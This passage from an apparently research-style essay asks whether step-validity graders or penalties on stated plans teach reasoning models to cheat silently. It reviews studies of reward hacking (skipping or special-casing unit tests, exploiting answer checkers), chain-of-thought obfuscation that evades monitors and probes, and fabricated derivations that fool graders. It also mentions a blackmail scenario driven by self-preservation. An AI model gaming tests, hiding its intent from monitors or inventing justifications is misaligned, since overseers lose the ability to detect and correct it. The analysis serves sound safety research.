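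A penalty of 1 for stating the plan would reduce the first figure to −0.065, below 0.48. A penalty of only 0.3 would reduce it to 0.635, so writing the plan would still increase the average reward. But cheating without first writing down the plan earns the full reward of 1 in either case, so even a weak penalty favors a model that can do this.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that planning sentences influence what follows. They had a reasoning model work on ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence in its solutions, they regenerated the rest of the solution 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty changed the distribution of final answers more than sentences that carried out calculations did. However, these were plans for solving a problem honestly, and the answer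 to a mathematics problem is only a rough stand-in for a decision to cheat.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to misconduct. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. Models often repeat an idea after a researcher deletes it, so the team kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed out, then measured how much the final decision changed. Removing a plan, such as one to threaten someone with exposure of an affair, had a relatively large effect, while removing statements about self-preservation had almost none.

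Macar and colleagues did not train the models, but their results suggest which sentences an outcome reward would help preserve. If blackmail earned a reward, training would tend to reinforce the written plan, because the plan makes blackmail more likely, but would do little to reinforce the stated motive. A monitor might then still detect the plan after the model had stopped stating its motive.

Baker and colleagues saw results consistent with this when they trained a model on coding tasks with no grader reading its reasoning. As training went on, the model cheated more often and more openly. Halfway through, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught almost every cheat. The monitor had not changed, so detection improved because of changes in the model's text. The experiment did not test whether the stated plans caused the cheating. When the researchers penalized stated plans, the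 model still managed simple cheats without them, so a written plan may have helped with those cheats but was not necessary. The researchers expect more complex cheats to be harder without explicit reasoning.

The same mechanism can also discourage a model from disclosing a plan to cheat. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* points out that innocent-looking reasoning can make innocent-looking outputs more likely, so rewarding those outputs can also reinforce that reasoning.

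### When only valid steps earn a reward

If the developer drops the outcome reward and grades only the validity of the steps, the stricter scores give rewards of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and C, and 1.0 for D. The average is 0.65, so the advantages are +0.15, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.35. An honest attempt with a wrong answer now earns more reward than a cheat with the right one. Reading the answer key earns nothing in itself, so the model has much less reason to cheat. B and C still receive the same reward.

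This setup is closest to the original safety case for process supervision. Baker and colleagues quote the research organization Ought, which described process-based supervision as "safety by construction", but they argue for keeping some outcome-based supervision so that models can express their reasoning with few constraints. They also suggest that developers might apply process supervision to only part of the chain of thought.

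This leaves the grader as the only thing the model can exploit. With the lenient scores, attempts B and C receive full marks for one true remark and no derivation, and the model could earn just as much by writing only the remark. Tiwari and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they trained a small model on scores from the Qwen grader alone. The grader checks for wrong steps and gives a solution the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error.

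When trained with a Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the model failed differently, by writing elaborate but flawed solutions. Its reward rose above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

Such failures do not always occur. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step grader without human step labels or known answers, using a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. They used the grader's scores as the only reward for three mathematics models. Two finished training with no sign of reward hacking and did somewhat better than the same models trained on verified final answers. The smaller of the two gained about 4 percentage points on average across three tests. The third model learned to exploit the grader before training ended. A grader of the same design trained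 on human labels did worse, and when its scores were the only reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for one of the models.

None of these experiments gave the model an answer key or any other way to cheat on the task, so they do not show whether a validity-only reward preserves stated plans. They do show that when a model exploits a step grader, the reasoning itself is the misconduct, whereas reading an answer key is an action that the reasoning may or may not mention. A developer can find the repeated sentence by reading the solutions, or notice the problem by checking the answers against known ones without using the result as a reward.

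A common remedy for this kind of collapse is to add a reward for verified answers, which is meant to keep a model from relying entirely on the grader's weaknesses. Gadetsky and colleagues tested an earlier recommendation to combine step scores with this reward on 10% of the problems. On those problems, a model would again be rewarded for reading an answer key.

### Equal rewards do not protect the plan

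B and C earn the same reward, so the grading favors neither hiding a plan nor disclosing it. If the model starts leaving out its plans for some other reason, the grading will not discourage this.

The term that keeps a model close to its reference model offers some protection, because it discourages any change, including in how often the model writes down its plans. But developers do not always use it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that models trained with rule-based answer checkers can do without it, and dropping it saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* kept the term, but in its repeated training rounds it replaced the reference model with the latest trained model. If disclosure fell slightly in one round, the next round would then start from that lower rate.

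Without such a term, the balance between open and silent cheating may shift even when advantages are equal. If a group contains nine open attempts like B and one silent attempt like C, all with the same positive advantage, training reinforces open cheating nine times and silent cheating once. The more common habit can therefore become even more common, although both get the same reward. This would help preserve disclosure in a model that usually writes down its plans, but it would entrench silence in one that usually doesn't.

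Monitorability can fall even without a penalty on the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in two of three training environments when the model was rewarded only for the task. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on deliberately flawed rewards, and a monitor flagged on average only 18% of the attempts that exploited the flaws.

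## What happens when training penalizes stated plans to cheat?

Baker and colleagues published the best-known test of an intention-penalizing grader in March 2025. They began with a monitor whose verdicts had no effect on training. It read a frontier reasoning model's attempts to complete code so that it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of the code. Two hacks spread through nearly all of the training environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests.

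The researchers compared two versions of the monitor on these hacks. The version given only actions, such as code edits and commands, caught 60% of them, while the version also given the chain of thought caught 95%. These figures are recall, the share of actual hacks caught, and don't account for false alarms. Because the chain of thought revealed cheating so reliably, OpenAI asked, roughly, why not use the monitor's verdict in training to get rid of the cheating.

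### Training against the monitor

Baker and colleagues trained a model less capable than frontier models on coding tasks whose tests it could edit. Cheating meant subverting the tests instead of writing the code they were supposed to check. GPT-4o was the monitor and saw only the chain of thought. An attempt earned the reward if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. They also trained a baseline model on the same kind of task, with no penalty for triggering the monitor.

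The penalized model cheated less than the baseline and completed more tasks honestly. This is probably because openly cheating attempts no longer earned reward, so honest successes made up more of what training reinforced. But the model still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a developer counts all cheating or only undetected cheating. Suppose the baseline model cheats in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 570 of them, while the penalized model cheats in 250 and the monitor catches 5. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the direction of OpenAI's results.) Total cheating falls by more than half, but undetected cheating rises from 30 attempts to 245. The second model is much worse for a developer who reads flagged attempts to find and fix flaws in the tasks, because only 5 of its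 cheating attempts are flagged.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor in a way that puts no pressure on the reasoning. They discarded any attempt it flagged and had the model try again, up to 32 times. This takes extra computation, and it fails when a model cheats nearly every time. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of being flagged, all 32 would be flagged in fewer than one task in a thousand. At 98%, this would happen in about half of all tasks. A penalty looks attractive by comparison because it can change how often the model cheats.

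That benefit might not last, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose cheating always passes the tests, a fraction *u* of cheats escapes the monitor, and honest work succeeds 35% of the time and is never falsely flagged. Under OpenAI's reward rule, the average reward is then *u* for cheating and 0.35 for honest work. If the model announces 95% of its cheats, *u* is 0.05, and the average reward for honest work is seven times as high. But only the silent cheats are rewarded, so training makes them a larger share of all cheats. Once *u* exceeds 0.35, cheating again has a higher average reward than honest work.

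This suggests stopping early, and OpenAI says that light pressure on the reasoning can produce more capable and better-behaved models. But it is difficult to know when to stop, because the number of flags would fall whether the model was cheating less or hiding its cheating better. OpenAI warns that it will be hard to measure in practice when a model begins to hide its intent.

### How far the result carries

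The hacks in this experiment were simple enough to carry out without a written plan, so the result provides little evidence about hacks that need one. It is also unclear how a larger model would behave. It might be able to do more without writing down its reasoning, or it might solve more tasks honestly and have less to gain from cheating.

The monitor's lack of access to the model's actions matters more. OpenAI notes that the hidden hacks it observed would not have been possible with that access. Few developers would choose to penalize cheating this way if they could see the actions.

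Letting the monitor see the cheat does not solve the problem by itself. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write code with no chain of thought, so every penalty fell on the output. The model lost reward whenever a language-model judge flagged its answer as a hack. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model's honest coding skill finished far below that of a model trained with the loophole closed. The surviving hacks came with more reassuring explanation around the code than hacks in unmonitored runs. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy over training, so part of the failure came from the judge's limited skill rather than from penalizing outputs.

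The near-zero recall may also overstate how much information the reasoning lost, because Baker and colleagues measured it with the kind of monitor that the model had trained against. Training reinforced the attempts that got past that monitor, so its recall was bound to fall more than that of a reader not used in training. OpenAI's published example of a hidden hack contains a small sign of this. Near the end of several lines of ordinary debugging notes, the model mentions a "test adapted to behavior" as one option, which is a compressed description of what it then did. A suspicious reader might have noticed those words. The monitor's failure shows that the text had become much less informative, but some evidence of cheating may have remained.

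### Repeating the experiment on open models

OpenAI ran its experiment on its own models and training environments, so other researchers could not check it directly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes a similar test on public models and environments. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short Python problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model could write a general solution, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the right answers only for the two visible tests. The researchers first showed the model some examples of this cheat to make sure it would try both approaches. The monitor, another copy of the same model, read the problem and the chain of thought, and the reward was higher when it judged the solution genuine.

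Here the penalty worked at first and then failed. Hacking declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model began to hide its cheating in a way that fooled the monitor, and the hacking came back. The researchers saw similar results with three more models on these problems, one of them a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek. (Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's output.)

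They ran the same comparison on two other tasks. One used hard mathematics problems with a deliberately flawed answer checker that accepted any negative number as correct. In one example, a penalized model reasons its way to an answer of 1/2 for a problem about melting snowballs, then submits −50. The monitor, which saw only the reasoning, classified the solution as genuine. In the other task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, and a trivial statement that compiled earned the same reward as a faithful translation. On both tasks, monitor accuracy fell even without a penalty and fell further with one. Hacking also rose more slowly with the penalty than without it. The penalty therefore worsened concealment on all three tasks, but on these two it explains only part of the drop in monitor accuracy.

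*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the hiding on open models in two settings, chosen to differ in whether the model could earn the reward honestly. The Python problems had honest solutions. In the other setting, called Largest Island, only hacking could earn the reward, so a penalty on stated plans could only lead the model to give up the reward or to cheat without saying so.

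The same work also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes still had high recall for hacking while the model was writing its reasoning, even after the text had stopped alerting the monitor. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to measuring the intention separately from the statement. It is consistent with the penalty removing the stated plan but leaving in place whatever computation leads to the cheat. It does not prove this, because activity that helps predict a hack need not be a plan to commit one. It might, for example, reflect features of problems on which the model usually cheats.

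*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarizes 2025 work by MacDermott and colleagues, who held task accuracy constant and found that training incentives aimed against a monitor still reduced monitorability. This makes the loss harder to explain as a side effect of models getting better or worse at their tasks.

### Low scores that mean different things

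Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows how little a developer can infer when a monitor has stopped flagging anything. They penalized the model based on how early in its reasoning it had settled on its final answer, not for stating plans to cheat. They chose this measure because a model that plans to copy an answer from a visible test can settle on it at once. To measure this, they cut the reasoning short at a given point, had the model answer, and checked whether that answer matched the one from the full attempt.

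They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times with each of two versions of this penalty, changing only the random seed between runs of the same version. All six runs ended with a median penalty score of exactly zero, but hacks made up between 9% and 16% of the final attempts in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three. Many of the hacking models had learned to open with generic planning, which delayed the commitment to an answer past the point where the penalty checked for it.

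Zhou and Tao also tested a language model that rated how suspicious the reasoning and code were. They never used it in training because, in advance tests, it distinguished hacks from honest work no better than random guessing (it scored 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This result is a reason not to treat GPT-4o's 95% recall on OpenAI's tasks as typical. In that case, GPT-4o was monitoring a model that often stated its hacks outright, and it could also see the model's actions.

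Results vary between seeds, which limits what a single run can show about whether a penalty works. If a penalty appears to have removed cheating in one run, another seed might give the opposite result. To address this, Zhou and Tao propose a check that isn't used in training, such as running the model's code on hidden tests.

### Penalties that did reduce cheating

Some penalties have worked, and in most of the clear cases they applied to the cheating itself rather than the stated plan. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a testbed for studying reward hacking, subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the training setup detected a hack. Hacking fell below 20%, and honest performance continued to improve. Hacking also fell on other coding tests. With larger penalties, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate dropped from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on another test. This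 approach requires some way to tell whether an attempt was actually a hack. In the answer-key example, attempts B and C would lose the same amount, so the model would gain nothing by leaving out the plan.

When the truth about which responses cheat is not available, the results depend on how the penalty is set up. The Qwen3-4B experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* included a probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment. A penalty based on this probe prevented hacking from taking over when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking with new seeds, but there the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe could detect, by about as much as in runs where a cruder probe had failed. The model had therefore begun some of the learning that leads to evasion, even though its behavior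 looked good. The researchers also found that frequent or heavy penalties suppress hacking better but are more likely to teach evasion, because the reward then depends mostly on the monitor's verdict. Adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. In the calculation above, this raises the 0.35 that cheating has to beat.

The outcome also depends on how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Zhou and Tao adapted their environment from Taufeeque and colleagues, who had penalized models using a detector that read internal activity. According to Zhou and Tao, hacking and evasion were common in that earlier work when this restraint was weak, and honest behavior appeared when both the restraint and the penalty were strong enough. Most of these studies report only one fixed setting, which can easily miss the combinations that produce honest behavior.

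The most instructive counterexample does penalize the reasoning. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the researchers kept the monitor's penalty and added a second reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each attempt, they computed

log *P*(output given its own reasoning) − log [average *P*(output) given each reasoning in the group],

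with 16 attempts in a group. Suppose a model opens the answer key with probability 0.8 after writing that it will, and with an average probability of 0.2 across the reasoning in its group. The difference of natural logarithms is about 1.39. If the reasoning gives no hint and the probability is 0.2 in both terms, the difference is zero. The researchers then adjusted for output length and capped the reward.

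With this addition, the model unlearned hacking on the Python problems and never began hacking on the mathematics problems. On the Lean task, hacking fell substantially but did not disappear. Monitor accuracy stayed high on the Python and mathematics problems but held up less well on Lean. Although the added reward is not defined in terms of cheating, it probably works by keeping the reasoning informative, so that the monitor can still recognize cheats and they continue to be penalized.

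For comparison, the researchers also tried a reward based on ground truth, which gives +1 when the monitor's verdict on the reasoning is right and −1 when it is wrong. The table combines this with a monitor reward for unflagged attempts, set to 1 here for illustration. All four attempts in the table pass the task's own check.

| Attempt | Monitor reward | Reward for a right verdict | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
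| Cheats and states the plan | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Honest, not flagged | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Honest, but flagged by mistake | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the penalty alone, silent cheating would score higher than open cheating. With the second reward, open cheating scores higher than silent cheating, and transparent honest work still scores highest. On the Python and mathematics problems, the predictability reward led to nearly the same monitor accuracy as the second reward, although it never used information about which attempts were actually hacks.

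The hiding was also reversible in this setting. The researchers took the model that hacked most severely in the penalized Python runs and trained it further on predictability alone, with a term that discouraged changes to its outputs. Monitor accuracy recovered to about 79%, the level before any reinforcement learning, and hacking fell below its original rate even though the training did not reward that. The model had 7 billion parameters and the problems were short, so it is unknown whether a frontier model's reasoning would recover as easily.

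### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments settles whether a grader that scores only the correctness of reasoning would also teach a model to cheat silently. Baker and colleagues compared penalizing stated plans with not grading the reasoning at all, and they trained no models with a grader that scored reasoning for validity alone. Their result supports the claim that penalizing stated intentions can teach a model to cheat silently. The claim that correctness-only graders avoid this still rests on the argument that stating a plan to cheat doesn't change the score they give. The open-model replications also lack this comparison.

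According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues sort rewards on the reasoning by whether they align with the outcome reward, are unrelated to it or conflict with it, and find that conflicting rewards can suppress talk of unwanted behavior while preserving the behavior itself. This distinction is close to the one between scoring validity and penalizing a plan, but broader. A grader that scores only correctness could fall into any of the three groups, depending on what the outcome reward favors.

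The mathematics task with the faulty answer checker would suit a direct test. It has steps that a grader can score, a cheat that needs no mathematics, and a known correct answer for each problem, so researchers can identify every cheat without reading the reasoning. One group of models would train on the outcome alone, a second on the outcome plus step validity, and a third on the outcome plus a penalty for stated plans, each with several seeds. Researchers would mainly measure the share of cheats that the model announces. They would also report the number of cheats, because a strict step grader might reduce cheating so far that few cases remain to compare. The outcome-only group would be essential because monitor accuracy on this task fell even when no grader read the reasoning. Without that group, a researcher could blame the step grader for a drop that would have happened anyway.

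## When does a correctness-only grader reward concealment after all?

Attempts B and C tie only if the plan to cheat contains nothing the grader can mark wrong. But some misbehavior is itself faulty reasoning. A model may guess an answer it can't derive, look for steps that lead to an answer it already has, or assume the statement it has to prove. If it admits any of this in its chain of thought, the admission shows that the answer doesn't follow from the steps, and a grader that checks validity has to lower the score. The model gets full marks if it instead invents a derivation that the grader accepts.

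Published graders apply this standard. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a clear example of a correctness-only grader, a prompt that tells a language model to report only mathematical errors. The prompt counts unjustified steps and gaps in reasoning as mathematical errors, and an answer copied from a key has both. The grading rules in *DeepSeekMath-V2* require a solution to prove a result even when it cites a paper for it, and presumably they would require the same when it cites an answer key.

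### What the admission costs

Suppose attempt B now has five steps. In the first three, the model writes that it needs the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5, that multiples of 15 appear in both lists, and that it must subtract them once. In the fourth, it writes that it will read the answer key, and in the fifth, "The key gives 2,418, so the answer is 2,418." The grader accepts the first three steps, and it accepts the fourth because the plan makes no mathematical claim. It rejects the fifth because it requires the answer to follow from the steps. Four of the five steps pass, so with *w* = 0.5 the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4.

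In a new version of attempt C, the model reads the key without saying so and writes five steps to fit the number it found. It claims that the multiples of 3 sum to 1,668, that the multiples of 5 sum to 1,050, that multiples of 15 appear in both lists, that the multiples of 15 sum to 300, and that 1,668 + 1,050 − 300 = 2,418. The correct sums for the multiples of 3 and 15 are 1,683 and 315. The model's figures are each 15 too low, so the errors cancel in the last step. If the grader misses both errors, all five steps count as valid and the reward is 1.5.

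With attempt A at 0.4 and attempt D at 1.5, the group average is 1.2. The admission gets an advantage of +0.2 and the invented derivation +0.3, so training reinforces both cheats but reinforces the invented derivation more. That difference of 0.1 can matter over a whole run. Suppose the reference model writes nine admissions for every invented derivation. Under the formula for a model that training keeps close to its reference, the ratio falls to about six to one when β = 0.25. At DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04, it falls to about 0.74 to one, so invented derivations outnumber admissions.

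The grader still does not penalize the plan, since a model that announced it would read the key and then wrote the same false derivation would also get 1.5. The reward falls only when the model gives the key as its reason for the answer. In practice, a language-model grader that had just read the plan would probably check the derivation more closely, so a model might do better by leaving out both the plan and the fact that its answer came from the key.

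Which cheat earns more depends on how often the grader catches the invention's errors. If it catches both wrong sums, only three of the five steps are valid and the invention earns 1.3, less than the admission's 1.4. If the grader misses both errors with probability *a* and otherwise catches both, the invention earns 1.3 + 0.2*a* on average, which is more than the admission earns only when *a* exceeds 0.5. This threshold doesn't depend on *w*.

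The threshold depends on partial credit. Suppose one bad step reduces the whole step score to zero, as roughly happens when a solution is scored by its worst step. An admission and a detected invention then earn the same score, and an undetected invention earns more, so inventing a step raises the model's expected score however small the chance of escaping detection. The strictest way of combining step scores therefore gives a model the most reason to make up a derivation.

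### When the checker makes no mistakes

With a perfect checker, *a* is zero, so any derivation that passes is a real proof, whatever led the model to write it. A model that had guessed 2,418 or read it in a file would still need the true sums to get full marks. Working backward from a known answer doesn't make a proof less valid, because its validity doesn't depend on the order in which the steps were found.

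Formal proof checkers come close to this ideal. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) bases the reward on whether Lean accepts the model's complete proof. In *VeriLogic* (2026), the model can try to prove either a statement or its negation, and Lean checks the attempt, so guessing which is true is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes proofs that compile in Lean or Isabelle, another proof checker, as guaranteed correct. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and a model that writes its own statement can choose a trivial one.

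Informal checking has a much weaker record, even among people. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) says that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too common to catalogue. Kempe's claimed proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, stood for more than a decade before Heawood refuted it. Kempe made an honest mistake, but readers can similarly fail to notice when a model invents a derivation for a correct answer.

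A perfect checker does not restore the tie for a model that can write a real proof. If the model reads the key and supplies the correct derivation, it earns 1.5, while the admission still earns 1.4. The chain of thought no longer reveals that the model opened the file, though a log of commands would. The developer has still lost less than with a false derivation, because the answer has real support and the model has shown that it can produce the argument.

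### Models already write reasons to fit an answer

Models can write such derivations without any training on validity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called the reasoning motivated when the hint made a model switch to the suggested choice. The most effective hint was an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, with a request that the model explain its reasoning.

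The researchers then looked at cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. A probe of the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full text. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5 nano. Other probes could recover the suggested choice near the beginning of the reasoning and again near the end, but hardly at all in the middle, which is consistent with the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. Because these comparisons exclude reasoning that mentioned the hint, they don't show how often models admit to using one.

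Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, so most of their hints were wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar design in which the hints always point to a wrong option, including one presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. Any argument for a wrong option must contain a mistake, and a perfect checker would find it. An accurate answer key is harder to deal with, because a right answer can have both a real derivation and an invented one.

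A model may have an answer in advance even without a file that contains it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "Miracle Steps", where a solution suddenly states the right result after invalid or disconnected steps. They made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems where the model had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. The researchers think memorized answers are a likely cause of Miracle Steps, but their evidence is correlational.

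To discourage such solutions, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The schemes required explicit logical links between steps, so a model that wrote "I remember that the answer is 809" would lose points. They trained a small grader to apply the schemes. On a test of detecting flawed solutions, where a perfect score is 1, it scored 0.69 and a general step grader scored 0.38. They then used its scores as the reward instead of checking final answers.

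Much of the effect was real improvement. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and the share of AIME 2024 competition problems for which the model found at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Unverified assumptions, such as treating a triangle as equilateral when the problem doesn't say it is, fell much less, from 213 to 167. They may have survived more often because they look more like ordinary mathematics than a missing derivation does.

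Of the solutions to which the grader gave full marks, 17.6% still reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so an invented derivation could still earn full marks. Gemini wrote the marking schemes and also judged the trained models' solutions, so it could have missed the same faults twice, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. Mang and colleagues did not count admissions of guessing or recall, so their results don't show whether the training made such admissions rarer, or how many of the Miracle Steps that disappeared became convincing but false derivations.

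### How flawed derivations get past learned graders

Bista warns that if a step grader rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Graders can miss obvious errors. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a step grader gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. That grader was ranking candidate solutions, so no model had learned to exploit it.

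Some of Tiwari and colleagues' perturbation tests are relevant to invented derivations. When they removed the question and left only the solution, the Qwen grader's average score fell by just 0.07. When they changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it, the Qwen grader's score fell by 0.85 on average, but the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader's fell by only 0.45. A derivation with false numbers would thus have a much better chance of passing the Skywork grader.

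The same researchers searched for text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. Adding 100 tokens raised the smallest Skywork grader's average score on eight unseen solutions from about 0.31 to 0.92. The added text was typically formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The search used the grader's internal calculations, which a model in training can't see. It also barely worked on the larger Skywork grader and failed on the Qwen one. Still, the result shows that a weak grader can give a high score that depends little on the mathematics.

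Graders of complete proofs have similar trouble. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad with deliberately inserted errors, and the models' grades fell short of expert-level agreement. A developer may also be unable to use the best grader, because a slow grader holds up the whole training run. *QED-Nano* (2026) used the relatively small GPT-OSS-20B as the judge during training for this reason.

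Using the same model to write and grade proofs adds another weakness. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, tried this in separate calls so that the grader could not see the writer's working. The grader still often missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to the writer and grader having the same reasoning tendencies. Anything a model made up would probably be most convincing to this kind of grader.

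Repeated checking lets fewer invalid proofs through. The final system in *AdvancedMathBench* accepts a proof only if eight checks all accept it. As an invented example, suppose one check accepts 95% of valid proofs and rejects 32% of invalid ones. If eight such checks were independent, only about 5% of invalid proofs would pass, but about a third of valid proofs would fail. Checks by one model miss some of the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. If one bad step reduces the step score to zero, even a 5% chance of passing gives a higher expected score than an admission that is certain to fail.

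A developer who wants admissions can reward them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* had a model write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Before training on this, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the assessment, which earned more the closer it came to the grader's score. These are the highest rewards possible for a proof with a fatal flaw:

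| What the model writes about its flawed proof | Grader catches the flaw | Grader misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 |

If *m* is the chance that the grader misses the flaw, admitting it earns 0.24 + 0.52*m* on average and denying it earns *m*. Admitting it earns more as long as the grader catches more than half of such flaws. When the grader misses one, the model earns less for correctly admitting it than for denying it. The model therefore learns partly to predict the grader, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes the aim as making the model aware of its reward function.

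### Steps that add nothing

A model can also exploit a step grader with correct steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen2 model on mathematics problems, with a reward that added a score for the right answer to the sum of all the step scores. After one pass through the training problems, the model solved 11.16% of the test problems, down from 24.90% before training. When trained on the answer reward alone, it reached 30.58%.

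The model had learned to write correct but unnecessary steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one attempt, early steps such as "Understand pattern" scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while late ones such as "ready" and "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. All these scores were positive, so each extra step increased the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues introduced two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so good steps score zero and poor ones score below it. "Delta" replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. With Clip and Delta combined, the model solved 31.44% of the test problems. They also tried penalizing length directly and averaging over length, but in tests on artificial solutions, either method could still favor repetition.

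The remedies can change the incentive to state a plan, but the researchers had no reason to test this. The table uses the earlier invented scores of 0.98 for the true remark about multiples of 15 and 0.40 for an answer without a derivation. It compares attempt C with two versions of attempt B, one where the grader scores the plan high and one where it scores the plan low. It also includes the logarithmic step reward from Bista.

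| How the step scores add up | C, no plan | B, plan scores 0.97 | B, plan scores 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.38 | 2.35 | 1.43 |
| Clip with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.94 | −0.97 | −3.93 |

With a plain sum, stating the plan raises the total reward even when the grader gives that step a very low score. Clip removes that bonus and turns a low score into a penalty. The logarithmic reward subtracts something for every sentence that scores below 1, so even a plan with a high score slightly lowers the total. Under Delta, a plan that comes after the first step does not change the total. But training credits each step with its own score, so it would still favor a calculation that scores 0.95 over a plan that scores 0.05 at the same point.

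The single-word steps suggest that a step grader can give very low scores to text that contributes nothing to the solution. If a plan to read the answer key scored like "ready" or "nothing", Clip with a threshold of 0.9 would penalize it by between 0.7 and 0.8. A remark that the problem is difficult might be penalized just as much. The grader would then penalize stated plans to cheat even though it wasn't designed to, and a monitor would lose the same evidence as it would under a deliberate penalty.

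Other remedies for reward hacking also have drawbacks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists two. One scores a solution by its weakest step, so a single rejected sentence can decide the score, and that is when a model gains the most from inventing a derivation. The other, for code, bases the reward on the result of running the program. Applied to the worked example, it would not distinguish B from C, because both give the right answer.

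Grading for validity doesn't always shorten the reasoning. In the experiments by Mang and colleagues, it made solutions longer, as the model tried to write out complete derivations. Such grading gives a model more reason to write mathematics, but it doesn't increase the reward for an off-topic sentence.

### Plans that contain no error

These pressures all apply to faulty mathematics or to sentences that contribute nothing to a solution. Many of the plans that developers most want to detect are neither. Suppose a coding model writes, "The tests check only two inputs. If I return stored answers for those two, the tests will pass." The premise is true and the conclusion follows. Another model might reason that a user never reads the logs and will therefore believe a false report that a task is finished. This plan is deceptive, but its reasoning is valid, so a grader that scores only validity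 has no reason to penalize it.

Stating the plan can help in such cases. Without the sentence about the two inputs, the stored answers in the code are unexplained, and a strict grader might treat that as a gap. For misuse of a tool or deception of a user, a correctness-only grader therefore either is neutral or rewards disclosure slightly, as long as it does not penalize off-topic sentences.

An invented derivation also leaves more evidence than an unstated plan. The false sums of 1,668 and 300 remain in the text, where a better checker can find them later, while the original attempt C has no such errors. But a model that learns to write convincing false justifications for an answer might learn to justify other misbehavior the same way. None of the experiments on step and proof graders tested for this.

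Whether a correctness-only grader rewards concealment therefore depends on how it treats the sentence that reveals the misbehavior. Any grader that demands a derivation has to reject "The key gives 2,418, so the answer is 2,418," because the answer key is a bad reason for a mathematical conclusion. "I will read the answer key" isn't a reason for anything, so it lowers the reward only if the grader also penalizes sentences that contribute nothing to the mathematics.

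## Can intentions disappear from the reasoning when nobody grades it?

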